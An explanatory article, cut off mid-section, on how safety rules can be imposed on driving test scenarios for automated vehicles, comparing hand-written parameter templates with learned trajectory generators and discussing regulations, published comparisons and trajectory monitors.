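# How to impose safety rules on driving scenarios generated by machine learning

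## Two ways to make a test scenario: named parameters or learned trajectories

An automated vehicle is a car, truck or shuttle that software drives for at least part of a journey. Before the vehicle carries the public, its developer has to show that the software copes with traffic, and much of that evidence comes from simulation. Each simulated test runs a scenario, which consists of a road layout, the starting states of all road users and their motion over time, usually a matter of seconds. One road user is the vehicle under test, which papers often call the ego vehicle. Another may be the attacker, whose motion creates the danger. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020), using terms from the standard ISO/PAS 21448, calls a scenario with pass/fail criteria a test case.

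Engineers can write a scenario by hand, as a template with a few named parameters such as the gap at which another car cuts in. Or they can train a model on recorded traffic to generate the motion of every car in the scene. Safety rules are easy to apply to the template's parameters. The trained model has no named parameters like these, which causes most of the difficulty in imposing rules on its output.

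Approval authorities have a stake in this. The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026), and manufacturers must ensure that their virtual test tools meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). A proposed UN Global Technical Regulation requires virtual, track and real-world tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Regulators still lean towards templates, though. A French government document on scenario methods describes a core of roughly ten "essential" scenarios that every system has to face, most of which have parameters (DGITM, 2025).

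### Why recorded driving falls short

Developers test automated vehicles in scenarios because waiting for something to go wrong on the road would take too much driving. NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, estimates in *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* that 16,750 people died on US roads in the first half of 2026. Potter, in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, gives the rate as 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, so a fleet as safe as human drivers would cover about 98 million miles between deaths. Validating a vehicle at that level takes hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, according to Liu and Feng (2022) in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*.

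Deaths are an extreme measure, and one might hope for plenty of near misses in the data. There are very few. de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, worked with highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They treated each of more than 100,000 vehicles in turn as the vehicle under test and found 2,992 cut-ins, without a single collision or near-collision in the original data. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, searched 25,906 recordings made by the robotaxi company Waymo, each 9.1 seconds long, or about 65 hours in all. They found 706 cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car. Only 61 of those yielded a time to collision at all. (Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, so it exists only while the rear vehicle is gaining on the one ahead.)

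A model that reproduced such recordings perfectly would produce danger at the same low rate, so the danger usually has to come from somewhere other than the data. Training harder on the whole data set is a poor remedy. Liu and Feng consider a network for which only a fraction $\rho$ of the examples carries information about safety, while the rest contribute zero on average to the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the network. Under an independence assumption, averaging over all the examples gives a gradient estimate with at least $1/\rho$ times the variance of one that ignores the uninformative examples, which is at least a million times the variance when $\rho = 10^{-6}$.

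### From words to fixed numbers

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) defines three levels of detail that hand-written scenarios pass through. It separates them because experts doing a hazard analysis need sentences they can discuss, while a test bench needs exact values it can execute. A *functional* scenario is a description in words. A *logical* scenario replaces the words with variables and gives each variable a range, and a *concrete* scenario picks one value from every range.

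In the functional scenario for a highway cut-in, for example, a car in the next lane moves in ahead of the vehicle under test. Four parameters are enough for a usable logical version.

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed of the vehicle under test | 15 to 35 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Gap, bumper to bumper, as the attacker crosses the lane line | 5 to 25 m | 7.6 m |
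| Speed difference (vehicle under test minus attacker) | 0 to 10 m/s | 3.0 m/s |
| Lane-change duration | 0.5 to 6 s | 2.5 s |

The ranges are illustrative, but the last three concrete values come from a real event in the Waymo recordings that Alhuraish and colleagues replay. Time to collision at the lane line is 7.6 divided by 3.0, or about 2.5 seconds.

Templates used in practice tend to have more parameters. *Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data* (2022) includes among its parameters the lane number and separate durations for the periods before, during and after the lane change. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) uses one hand-made template file per logical scenario, which a program fills with values from the highD recordings to make concrete scenarios.

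The template also has to specify how to turn the four numbers into positions over time. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, uses a simple rule for cut-ins. As de Gelder and Op den Camp describe it, the attacker holds its forward speed and drifts sideways at a constant rate until it has covered a lane width of 3.5 metres. If the cut-in lasts 2.5 seconds, the sideways speed is 1.4 m/s. *The ConScenD Dataset* uses a sinusoidal lane change instead, because that shape matched the measured trajectories best.

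A test built from named parameters leaves out any behaviour those parameters don't describe. In the replayed Waymo event, the attacker braked while merging, so the closing speed rose from 3.0 to 4.4 m/s and the time to collision fell to 1.1 seconds at a gap of 5.0 metres. The template version keeps speeds constant, which would leave 1.7 seconds at the same gap and make the test noticeably gentler than the original event.

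In return, the tester can make a scenario more dangerous by changing a parameter. highD contained no near-collisions, so de Gelder and Op den Camp created some, without having to train a model on dangerous cut-ins. They kept 362 of the cut-ins and simulated each one ten times, reducing the initial headway (the following distance expressed in seconds) from 2 seconds to 0.2 in equal steps.

Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025), in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*, put the construction into mathematics. A logical scenario is a map

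$$L: X \to \mathcal{C}, \qquad X \subset \mathbb{R}^n,$$

from a space $X$ of parameter values to the set $\mathcal{C}$ of concrete scenarios. Here $n$ is 4. They also clear up an ambiguity in the older definition of "concrete". An *attribute-level* concrete scenario fixes the starting conditions and leaves the motion to whatever driver models run in the simulator. A *trajectory-level* concrete scenario is the complete motion itself, moment by moment. Recordings are of the trajectory-level kind, and so is the output of most learned generators.

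### What a learned generator puts out

A learned generator is a model that is trained on recorded traffic and outputs new trajectories. Suppose it generates trajectories for ten vehicles over 5 seconds, at 10 steps a second, with four values per vehicle at each step (two position coordinates, heading and speed). The output is then 10 × 50 × 4 = 2,000 numbers, none of which is labeled "gap".

The gap is still in there, and a program can compute it. The program must first settle which vehicle is the attacker and which lane each vehicle occupies, then find the step $t^*$ at which the attacker's centre crosses the lane line. With $s$ for distance along the lane and $\ell$ for vehicle length,

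$$g(t^*) = s_{\text{attacker}}(t^*) - s_{\text{test}}(t^*) - \tfrac{1}{2}(\ell_{\text{attacker}} + \ell_{\text{test}}),$$

assuming $s$ refers to the vehicles' centres. Every step in this involves a choice that somebody has to write down. Alhuraish and colleagues needed eight conditions just to decide that a cut-in had happened, among them a minimum sideways speed of 0.3 m/s and a front bumper within 25 metres of the target. Even then the named quantities can slip. Their median lane-change duration is 0.60 seconds, yet the event they present as representative lasts 2.5. The likely reason is that the median runs from the crossing of the lane threshold, and the replay from the onset of the manoeuvre. With a template, nobody could make that mistake without noticing, because the author of the template defines the duration once and the simulator uses it.

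Models differ in how they generate the 2,000 numbers. Training always has roughly the same aim, which is to adjust the network's weights until recorded traffic is probable under the model, usually given the map and the first moments of the scene. Four families of models are relevant to what follows.

A **variational autoencoder** uses an encoder network to compress each recorded scene into a short list of numbers (say 32), called the latent vector, and a decoder network to rebuild the scene from it. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt scene and pulls the latent vectors towards a standard normal distribution. To generate a new scenario, one samples 32 numbers from that distribution and runs the decoder once.

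**Autoregressive models.** These build the scene one step at a time. The network learns the distribution of the next step given all earlier ones,

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

and sampling means drawing a step, appending it to the history and drawing again. A plain autoregressive model has no single latent vector. Its randomness is spread over the draws. The arrangement suits closed-loop simulation, in which road users and the vehicle under test keep reacting to each other, because the actual move of the vehicle under test can go into the history before the next draw.

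To train a **diffusion model**, a program mixes recorded trajectories $x_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$ according to $x_k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\varepsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_k$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level $k$ rises. The network learns to estimate the noise in the mixture. Sampling starts from pure noise the same size as a scenario (2,000 numbers) and removes a little at each of perhaps dozens of steps. The starting noise has the same role as the latent vector, but it is as large as the scenario unless the system runs the diffusion inside an autoencoder's smaller, compressed space. Between steps, a tester can adjust the partly denoised trajectories to influence the final sample.

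**Flow matching** is closely related to diffusion. In training, a straight line connects a noise sample $\varepsilon$ to a recorded scene $x$, with points $x_\tau = (1-\tau)\varepsilon + \tau x$. The velocity along the line is $x - \varepsilon$, and the network learns to predict it from $x_\tau$ and $\tau$ alone. To generate a scene, one draws noise and follows the predicted velocities from $\tau = 0$ to $\tau = 1$. In the basic version, the result depends only on the starting noise.

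People often call the scenarios from such models "unparameterised", meaning that an individual scenario has no set of named numbers of its own. The word is slightly unfortunate because the network may have many millions of parameters, its weights, which training sets once and which stay the same for every scenario. De Gelder and Op den Camp make a related point about generative adversarial networks, an older type of model in which a generator is trained against a second network that learns to tell generated data from real data. They argue that the latent variables of such a model are also parameters, but ones that "lack physical meaning", so the method is one more technique for reducing the number of parameters.

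They are right, as the notation of Neurohr and colleagues shows. A decoder is a map $D: Z \to \mathcal{C}$ from latent vectors to concrete scenarios, which has the same form as $L: X \to \mathcal{C}$. The difference is that each coordinate of $X$ has a name, a unit and a range that someone chose for a reason. A tester can set the seventh entry of a latent vector to 1.3, but can't tell beforehand whether the gap will shrink, a different car will brake, or both.

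### An older map of the field

Much of the literature still sorts its methods by a scheme from Ding, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation*, so it helps to know it, as history. *Data-driven* generation uses only collected recordings, by replaying them or by fitting a model to them. *Adversarial* generation runs the vehicle under test in the simulator and uses its responses to search for scenarios that cause trouble. *Knowledge-based* generation brings in rules from experts or other outside information, as constraints or as guidance. The common goal, in their formulation, is to choose a scenario distribution $p_\theta$ that maximises the expected risk

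$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[g(F(x))\right],$$

where $F$ is the driving system, $x$ a scenario and $g$ a measure of danger (not the gap, here). Ding and colleagues judged that most methods of the time could deliver realism or danger, but not both together.

Later surveys classify the methods differently. *A Taxonomy and Comprehensive Survey of Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) divides them into rule-based, data-driven and learning-based methods, and lists hybrids of symbolic rules and generative learning as an emerging direction. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) separates models of individual agents from models of the whole environment, and data-driven methods from those informed by theory. The 2022 categories are still a decent list of the techniques a generator can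 combine, but they overlap: a generator that learns from recordings, is steered towards situations that are difficult for a particular vehicle and has to respect written rules belongs in all three.

### Where a rule attaches

Suppose a rule requires the time to collision to be at least 2 seconds as the attacker crosses the lane line. For the four-parameter cut-in, this is an inequality between two named parameters, $g \geq 2\,\Delta v$, where $g$ is the gap and $\Delta v$ is the speed difference. The concrete scenario in the table passes because its gap of 7.6 metres exceeds the required 6.0. If the speed difference rises to 4 m/s, the scenario fails, and the tester can repair it by setting the starting gap to at least 8 metres. The check and the repair both happen before any simulation runs. Menzel and colleagues explicitly allowed such conditions between parameters in a logical scenario,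 but Neurohr and colleagues note that the OpenSCENARIO file standard left them out. A tester may therefore have to keep the inequality in a separate script, which is only a minor inconvenience.

In a generated scenario, the tester first has to compute the gap and the closing speed from the motion of both vehicles. Suppose these give a time to collision of 1.6 seconds. The tester has no parameter to set to change that value. Moving the attacker 2 metres forward at a single step adds 20 m/s to its speed for that step, because a step lasts a tenth of a second. Moving its whole trajectory forward by 2 metres preserves its speeds but may make it hit the car ahead, and the drivers behind would still be responding to its old position. A consistent change has to be made through the model's latent vector, sampling steps or training. The rule then depends on a quantity computed from 2,000 outputs of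 a network that nobody can interpret.

The contrast is less sharp once the vehicle under test reacts. No template parameter gives the smallest gap during the whole test, because that gap depends on how the vehicle brakes. A rule about it therefore requires measuring simulated motion, even in a hand-written scenario. Templates also help little with trajectories that came from elsewhere. Deciding whether such a trajectory belongs to a logical scenario means inverting the map $L$, and Neurohr and colleagues warn that this can become as hard as solving a non-linear partial differential equation when the underlying driver model is unknown. For this task they recommend declarative descriptions, which are statements that a trajectory either satisfies or breaks, regardless of how it was produced. Rules for learned generators take this form, often in signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules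 about measured quantities over time.

### Three kinds of safety logic

Safety logic here means the rules that a test scenario must obey. These rules only partly overlap with those that the vehicle under test must obey.

*Physical limits* determine whether a motion is possible. Cars cannot pass through each other or brake at 20 m/s², and their positions must be consistent with their speeds. A template satisfies most of these limits by construction, but the extremes of its parameter ranges still need checking. The ranges in the table permit a 3.5-metre lane change in 0.5 seconds, which would require an average sideways speed of 7 m/s. Raising the minimum duration fixes this for every scenario the template can produce. A generator, however, can break a physical limit for any vehicle at any time step.

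*Traffic rules* cover speed limits, red lights, right of way, driving direction and following distances. The tester has to decide which vehicles must follow them. Background traffic should mostly comply, or the scene stops resembling the road it came from. The attacker should be allowed to tailgate and cut in too closely, because real drivers do both and the test is meant to examine that behaviour.

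*Test purpose* is what the scenario must contain to be worth running. In the cut-in, the attacker has to start in the next lane and move in ahead of the vehicle under test, close enough to affect it. The vehicle under test should also have a fair chance of avoiding a collision. Regulation 157 holds an automated system responsible for collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and testers learn little about a system from a crash that no driver could have prevented.

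Physical limits and traffic rules mostly forbid things, whereas the test purpose requires that something happen. A generator that produced only empty motorways would never break a speed limit or a law of physics, but it would be useless for testing. In practice, generators more often fail in the opposite way, because an optimiser can often raise a danger score fastest with a motion that no car could perform. Ding and colleagues observe that a badly chosen risk measure produces scenarios that are either too trivial to challenge the vehicle or too rare to occur in the real world.

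## Deciding whether a test needs named parameters

Whether a test needs named parameters depends on what the tester wants to claim. To claim that "the vehicle avoids a collision in every cut-in with a gap above 12 metres and a speed difference below 10 m/s", the tester must have controlled the gap and the speed difference. The tester doesn't need to control either to claim that "in 10,000 scenes resembling this city's traffic, the vehicle crashed in 14", but the scenes do have to resemble the city's traffic.

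Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Representation of Autonomous Driving Scenario Difficulty Based on Adversarial Policy Search*, describe the same trade-off in terms of modelling methods. Scenarios built on expert models are interpretable, meaning that a person can tell what each number stands for, but they depend on a lot of expert experience and on simplified conditions. Models fitted to data capture more of how traffic behaves, but they are black boxes. A developer can, and probably should, make this choice test by test rather than once for a whole test programme.

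### What the names make possible

The most obvious benefit of named parameters is that they make test coverage easy to state. With the cut-in template, an engineer can say that the tests included gaps from 5 to 25 metres, and an assessor can object that drivers sometimes leave only 4. With a learned generator, a program can measure the gap in each scenario after it is generated and count how many fall between 5 and 7 metres. If there are none, drawing more samples might not produce any.

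*A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) scores generative tools for coverage on six dimensions, including road types and regional traffic rules. For regional diversity, it gives 0.75 to a tool trained on nuScenes, a data set from Boston and Singapore, where people drive on opposite sides of the road. A tool trained on Waymo recordings from the western United States gets 0.25. These scores are the survey's own judgments, based largely on what the training data contained. An assessor can't tell from them whether a given batch of tests included a close cut-in.

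Named parameters also let a tester search for the boundary between pass and fail. Suppose that at a speed difference of 8 m/s the vehicle under test passes with a gap of 25 metres and crashes with a gap of 5. The tester tries 15. If the vehicle passes, the boundary lies between 5 and 15, so the next try is 10. Each run halves the interval, and eight runs locate the boundary to within 8 centimetres, whereas a grid with 10-centimetre steps takes 201 runs. Repeating the search at ten speed differences takes 80 runs and gives a curve that separates passes from crashes. The method assumes that the result changes only once as the gap shrinks. A planner that brakes for medium gaps and swerves for small ones might pass, fail and pass again, so it is worth running a coarse grid first.

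Another kind of test repeats a scenario with one value changed. If the vehicle brakes late for an attacker that is 3 m/s slower, a tester will want to know what happens when the attacker is 2 m/s slower and everything else is the same. Anyone can save a generated scenario and replay it exactly, but changing only the speed is difficult.

Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026), in *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, measured how difficult it is. They trained a variational autoencoder with ten latent numbers on about 44,600 manoeuvres from German highways and checked how well each latent number predicted familiar quantities. One of them accounted for about three quarters of the variation in speed, which is better than one might fear. But the speed didn't respond in proportion when they changed that number, and the form of the response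 differed between types of manoeuvre. For the duration of the lane change, the best single latent number explained 2% of the variation. They conclude that steering through the latent numbers is unreliable, at least in a model trained this way. (There are methods for recovering usable parameters from learned scenarios, with costs of their own.)

Named parameters also help to explain a failure. If engineers know that the car crashes when the gap is below 9 metres and the lane change takes less than a second, they can start by checking the part of the software that detects lane changes. A crash in a generated scenario is recorded as a few thousand coordinates, so somebody has to work out which of the nine other vehicles contributed to it.

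### How quickly a grid becomes too large

Four parameters with ten values each make 10,000 combinations. If each run takes ten seconds of computing, one processor can run them all in 28 hours. Eight parameters make 100 million combinations, which would take that processor almost 32 years.

Eight parameters is a reasonable number. The cut-in template has four, and a tester might add the attacker's braking, the road friction, and the gap and speed of a car in front of the attacker. A thousand processors could run the whole grid in twelve days, which is feasible for a large company, but two more parameters would increase the time to more than three years. Searching for the boundary along one parameter saves little, because it still needs about eight runs for each of the ten million combinations of the other seven.

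Random sampling avoids the full grid, but the tester can no longer say that every combination was tested. Learned generators don't solve the counting problem either, because 2,000 coordinates are too many to sweep. They do place their samples roughly where real traffic is, so few runs go to combinations that never occur. Whether that is a good use of runs again depends on the claim, because an assessor may ask about a combination that is missing from the recordings.

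### Where templates misrepresent traffic

The first complaint about templates is that someone had to choose the shape of the manoeuvre. Mammen and colleagues also fitted a hand-written model to their highway data. It splits each manoeuvre into phases before, during and after the lane change, moves the vehicle sideways along an S-shaped curve, and changes the speed linearly within each phase. The sideways curve fitted decently, with an average $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of about 0.85, but the average for speed was about 0.21. For vehicles crossing several lanes to the left, the speed average was −0.18, which is a worse fit than a flat line at the mean speed.

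$R^2$ makes this look worse than it is, because speed varies little within most of these manoeuvres, and the typical error was only about 1 m/s. In a cut-in, however, an error of that size would change a closing speed of 3 m/s by a third. At 4 m/s, the time to collision across a 7.6-metre gap is 1.9 seconds instead of 2.5. Mammen and colleagues used the hand-written model only to extract parameters, though, and never tuned it to generate anything.

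More detailed templates can help. *Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data* compares lane changes rebuilt from four points and from two, and favours four. In one example, the two-point version had a root-mean-square error of 4.95 along the road and 0.15 across it, presumably in metres, so the path looked right but the timing was off. In the other example, the four-point version had the larger error along the road, and two examples are weak evidence.

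Another complaint is that a template includes a chain of interactions only if its author thought of it. For example, a lorry might slow for a merging car, and the driver behind the lorry might change lanes to avoid braking, which produces the cut-in. Testers can fill the scene with simulated drivers who follow rules, but Rahmani and colleagues point out that the standard rule-based models of car-following and lane-changing reproduce aggregate traffic better than the variety among individual drivers. A model trained on whole scenes at least has such chains in its training data.

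Critics also say that testers wrongly treat parameters as independent. Drivers tend to leave larger gaps at higher speeds, so drawing speed and gap separately produces too many fast cars a few metres apart. This matters a lot for claims about how often the vehicle will fail, but does no harm to a boundary search, which tries combinations regardless of how common they are.

### Comparisons on the same traffic

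No published study seems to run a scenario template and a neural generator on the same recorded traffic and score both for realism and coverage. Two come close, but one doesn't use a neural network and the other doesn't use templates.

de Gelder, Hof and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment*, used 63 hours of driving by 20 people in one instrumented car. The recordings contained 1,150 cases of a vehicle ahead slowing down and 289 cut-ins. For the hand-named version of the cut-in they took five parameters, a constant speed for the attacker and a sinusoidal sideways movement. For the alternative they described each cut-in by 103 numbers, mostly speeds and sideways positions at 50 instants. They then applied singular value decomposition, a standard piece of linear algebra that finds the combinations of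 those numbers along which the recordings vary most. Three combinations were enough for cut-ins. Braking needed four, the same as the hand-named version.

They fitted probability distributions to both kinds of parameters, drew 10,000 new scenarios from each and compared them with recordings they had held back. Their score is

$$M = W(Z,G) + 0.25\,\bigl[W(Z,G) - W(X,G)\bigr],$$

where $G$ is the generated set, $X$ the training recordings and $Z$ the recordings held back. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least amount of shifting that turns one set into the other. The bracket penalises a generator that stays too close to its training data. Lower is better, and a set can score badly either by containing unrealistic scenarios or by missing part of the real variety. These are the median scores over 200 random splits of the data, using a flexible distribution (kernel density estimation)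 throughout:

| Parameters | Vehicle ahead brakes | Cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-named, dependence modelled | 2.65 | 1.70 |
| Hand-named, treated as independent | 2.31 | 1.67 |
| Derived from data, dependence modelled | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| Derived from data, treated as independent | 0.99 | 1.28 |

The shape of the manoeuvre makes a large difference here, and the hand-written shapes do worse than the derived ones although they use at least as many parameters. Assuming that the parameters are independent matters much less than one might expect. It made the derived braking scenarios worse and the hand-named ones slightly better. It did serious harm only when the hand-named braking parameters were also forced into a bell curve, which worsened the score from 2.58 to 4.76.

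I'd discount the size of the gap somewhat, because the decomposition picks the combinations that best reproduce the same weighted numbers used to compute the Wasserstein distance.

The comparison also covers only ordinary driving. De Gelder and colleagues note that the method is unlikely to produce a reckless cut-in if the data contain none.

The derived coordinates fit better than named parameters, but changing one coordinate can change several named parameters at once. In the braking scenario, raising the first coordinate by one unit shortens the scenario by 1.5 seconds, lowers the initial speed by 15 km/h and lengthens the following time by 0.28 seconds. Unlike a neural decoder, the method is linear, so a tester can still directly require a following time of exactly one second and sample only scenarios that have it.

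*On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) takes a middle approach that keeps named parameters. Each logical scenario has ordinary parameter ranges, and a separate neural network, trained on recorded traffic, estimates how likely each combination of values is. This accounts for dependence between parameters, but because the network only rates combinations, it doesn't change the scenario's hand-written shape.

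*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (Liang, 2025) compares SUMO, an open-source simulator that moves each vehicle by hand-written rules, with simulators learned from data. SUMO has fewer than 100 adjustable parameters, such as a driver's reaction time, and they describe drivers rather than scenarios. Each simulator received one second of recorded Waymo traffic and continued it for eight seconds. A public benchmark then scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the simulated speeds, distances, collisions and road-keeping resembled the recordings. SUMO scored 0.653, and the best learned model, SMART, which has about 8 million weights, scored 0.751.

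Some of that gap comes from the conversion and not from the rules. Liang's software had to guess each vehicle's route and rebuild the road map in SUMO's format, which has no driveways. Over 60 seconds the order is less clear:

| Simulator | Collision rate | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|
| SUMO | 0.0047 | 0.0073 |
| SMART | 0.0035 | 0.0206 |
| TrafficBots v1.5 (learned) | 0.2507 | 0.1526 |

Even SMART, in one scene, sent left-turning cars into oncoming traffic without yielding, and several collided. So when a model generates an interaction that no template covers, the tester has to find out whether it reflects real traffic or is the model's mistake. The recordings may not fully represent real driving either. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared Waymo's data set with separately collected driving from Phoenix.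 The Phoenix behaviour fell outside the data set's range when vehicles set off at signals, followed each other and changed lanes. A model that scores well against the Waymo recordings may therefore still differ from real driving.

### Knowledge that a network can use and a person can read

Ding and colleagues say that one of the biggest obstacles to making a learned generator follow an expert's instructions is representing the expert's knowledge in a form that fits into a neural network and that people can still interpret. A network can't compute an error from an instruction like "Don't cut in recklessly", and people can't read a preference stored in a million trained weights.

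One attempt writes rules such as "vehicles must not overlap" and "vehicles must face along their lane" in first-order logic, attaches them to a tree that describes the scene, and applies them while searching a variational autoencoder's latent space. Another gives the generator a graph showing which road user's behaviour causes another's. People can read both the rules and the graph, but they also have to write them.

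A more common approach trains the network on scenes paired with a condition, which can be a number or a sentence, and lets the user supply the condition later. Ding and colleagues warn that such networks generalise poorly to conditions they didn't see in training. This is a serious limitation for safety testing because recordings contain so few dangerous scenes. Yang and colleagues get around the shortage by training an attacker in simulation, saving copies of it at successive stages of training, and teaching a second network to imitate them according to a difficulty setting between 0 and 1. At 0.2 the attacker barely disturbs the vehicle under test, and at the hardest settings it keeps interfering until they collide. This gives the tester one named parameter, but it has no unit, so a pass at difficulty 0.5 can't be translated into a gap or a speed.

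Ding and colleagues also recommend different combinations of methods for different aims. To find unknown weaknesses across many situations, they suggest sampling from a model of recorded traffic and then running an adversarial search. If the tester has specific requirements, they prefer writing these as constraints and editing recorded scenarios until the constraints hold. The results cluster around one situation, which is fine if that situation is the subject of the test. If the tester already has rules for building dangerous scenarios but wants more variety, they recommend keeping the rules and using an adversarial search to learn the parameter values, which amounts to an automated search over a template.

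This advice is sensible, but it rests on reasoning about the methods, not on a trial comparing the combinations. Adversarial search can also make a comparison between two versions of the driving software misleading. Ding and colleagues point out that an attacker trained step by step against one vehicle may pose no risk to another that takes a different route. The new version could then look safer merely because the attacker was trained to hit the old one.

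### What standards and regulators ask for

As of December 2026, the older documents mostly describe scenarios in terms of manoeuvres and parameters. ISO 34502, a 2022 standard, sets out a framework for scenario-based safety evaluation. It sorts critical scenarios by whether the problem comes from perception, other traffic or vehicle control. Its traffic scenarios include manoeuvres such as cut-ins, which suit templates well.

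UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, goes furthest towards a formula. Its guidance describes a cut-in by the speeds of both vehicles, the distance between them and the attacker's sideways speed. As adopted in 2020, the regulation requires the system to avoid a collision if the time to collision, when the attacker enters the lane, exceeds

$$\frac{\Delta v}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}.$$

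The attacker must hold its speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The minimum time to collision is the time at which steady braking at 6 m/s² just removes the speed difference $\Delta v$, plus a little time to react. Multiplying this by $\Delta v$ gives a minimum gap, which is 1.8 metres at a speed difference of 3 m/s and 11.8 metres at 10 m/s. A tester can plot this curve on the same axes as the boundary found by search to see whether the vehicle complies.

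EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers the approval of driving systems in fully automated vehicles. It lists traffic scenarios for the assessment, including cut-ins. A separate part on the credibility of simulation requires the manufacturer to show that its virtual tools are fit for purpose.

The two UN rules of June 2026, a Global Technical Regulation and a UN Regulation (number 185, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*), rely less on prescribed tests. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session record on GlobalAutoRegs. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. China's representative said that China's national regulation would build on the draft and add more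 detailed provisions, so manufacturers may still face prescribed scenarios there.

Although the UN framework sets credibility criteria for virtual test tools, none of these four sets of rules appears to contain a provision specifically for learned scenario generators. A manufacturer is therefore free to use one, but must persuade the authority that the generated traffic is good enough for the claim it supports. This could change, since the motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), calls the regulations the beginning of an evolving framework.

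### Matching the generator to the test

Many test teams will want to use both kinds of generator. A learned generator can find a crash that nobody had imagined. An engineer can then rebuild the crash as a template with a few parameters, find the boundary between parameter values that produce the crash and those that don't, and check that the next software version has moved it. The template omits some detail, such as an attacker's braking during the merge, so the original trajectory is worth keeping as a separate test.

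| Purpose of the test | Generator to start with | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Show compliance with a limit on gap and speed | Template with a grid or boundary search | The limit and the template use the same quantities |
| Compare two software versions on one hazard | Template, or a saved generated scenario | Neither version faces an attacker trained against the other |
| Weight known hazards by how common they are | Template with a learned distribution over its parameters | Rare combinations get little weight |
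| Look for unknown weaknesses in busy traffic | Learned generator with adversarial search | It can produce interactions that no template includes |
| Make many realistic versions of one required situation | Learned generator with written constraints | The surrounding traffic stays close to recordings |
| Supply background traffic for a minute or longer | Rule-based simulator, or a learned one tested at that length | Small errors in learned models can build up |

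## Turning safety rules into checks on raw trajectories

To check a rule such as "keep a gap of 5 metres" on a generated scenario, a program has to work out lanes and neighbours from the coordinates, compute distances, times and braking rates, and compare them with limits over some part of the scenario. Engineers call a program that accepts or rejects finished scenarios this way a monitor. Much of the effort goes into details that look trivial, but collision rates from published monitors differ more than tenfold on recordings from the same data set.

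### Finding lanes, headings and neighbours

Maps for driving research usually store each lane as a centre line made of short segments. For each vehicle, the program looks for a nearby centre line that points roughly the way the vehicle faces. It then replaces the vehicle's x and y coordinates with the distance $s$ along that lane and the sideways offset $d$ from its centre. The vehicle ahead is the one in the same lane with the next larger $s$.

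Because several centre lines overlap at junctions, a program that picks a car's lane afresh at every step can assign a car going straight on to a turning lane for a tenth of a second. The calculation then leaves out the car in front of it. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by following one chain of lanes through forks and junctions. It names other lanes as "left of" or "right of" that chain, so the same rule works on any map.

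Most generators output a heading for each vehicle. If one doesn't, the program can estimate the heading from the direction of movement. This fails when a car is at a standstill, because a centimetre of jitter in its position can reverse the estimated heading. A simple remedy is to keep the last heading from when the car was clearly moving.

Lane coordinates also distort distances in bends. On a lane with a radius of 50 metres, two cars driving 3.5 metres outside the centre line are 21.4 metres apart along the curve when their $s$ values differ by 20 metres. The error hardly matters for a following distance, but it could make a collision check miss a collision or report a false one. Zeng and colleagues therefore check for collisions using the vehicles' rectangular footprints. The program projects both rectangles onto the four directions of their sides. If the projections are separated in at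 least one direction, the vehicles don't touch. The largest separation across the four directions serves as a signed distance, which is negative when the rectangles overlap.

Anyone who reuses another team's code should check whether positive or negative distances count as safe. Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the web page for a public benchmark of simulated traffic, defines a negative distance to the nearest object as a collision, but a negative distance to the road edge means that the vehicle is safely on the road. A check that treats only positive values as safe for both distances will reject every car that stays on the road.

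### Measuring danger in physical units

Suppose a car is 18 metres behind another and closing at 5 m/s, and neither driver reacts. The table covers the next three seconds.

| Time | Gap | Time to collision | Required braking | Gap minus 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 18 m | 3.6 s | 0.7 m/s² | 13 m |
| 1 s | 13 m | 2.6 s | 1.0 m/s² | 8 m |
| 2 s | 8 m | 1.6 s | 1.6 m/s² | 3 m |
| 3 s | 3 m | 0.6 s | 4.2 m/s² | −2 m |

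Required braking, which Ding and colleagues list as the deceleration rate to avoid the crash, is the steady deceleration that removes the closing speed $\Delta v$ just as the gap $g$ runs out:

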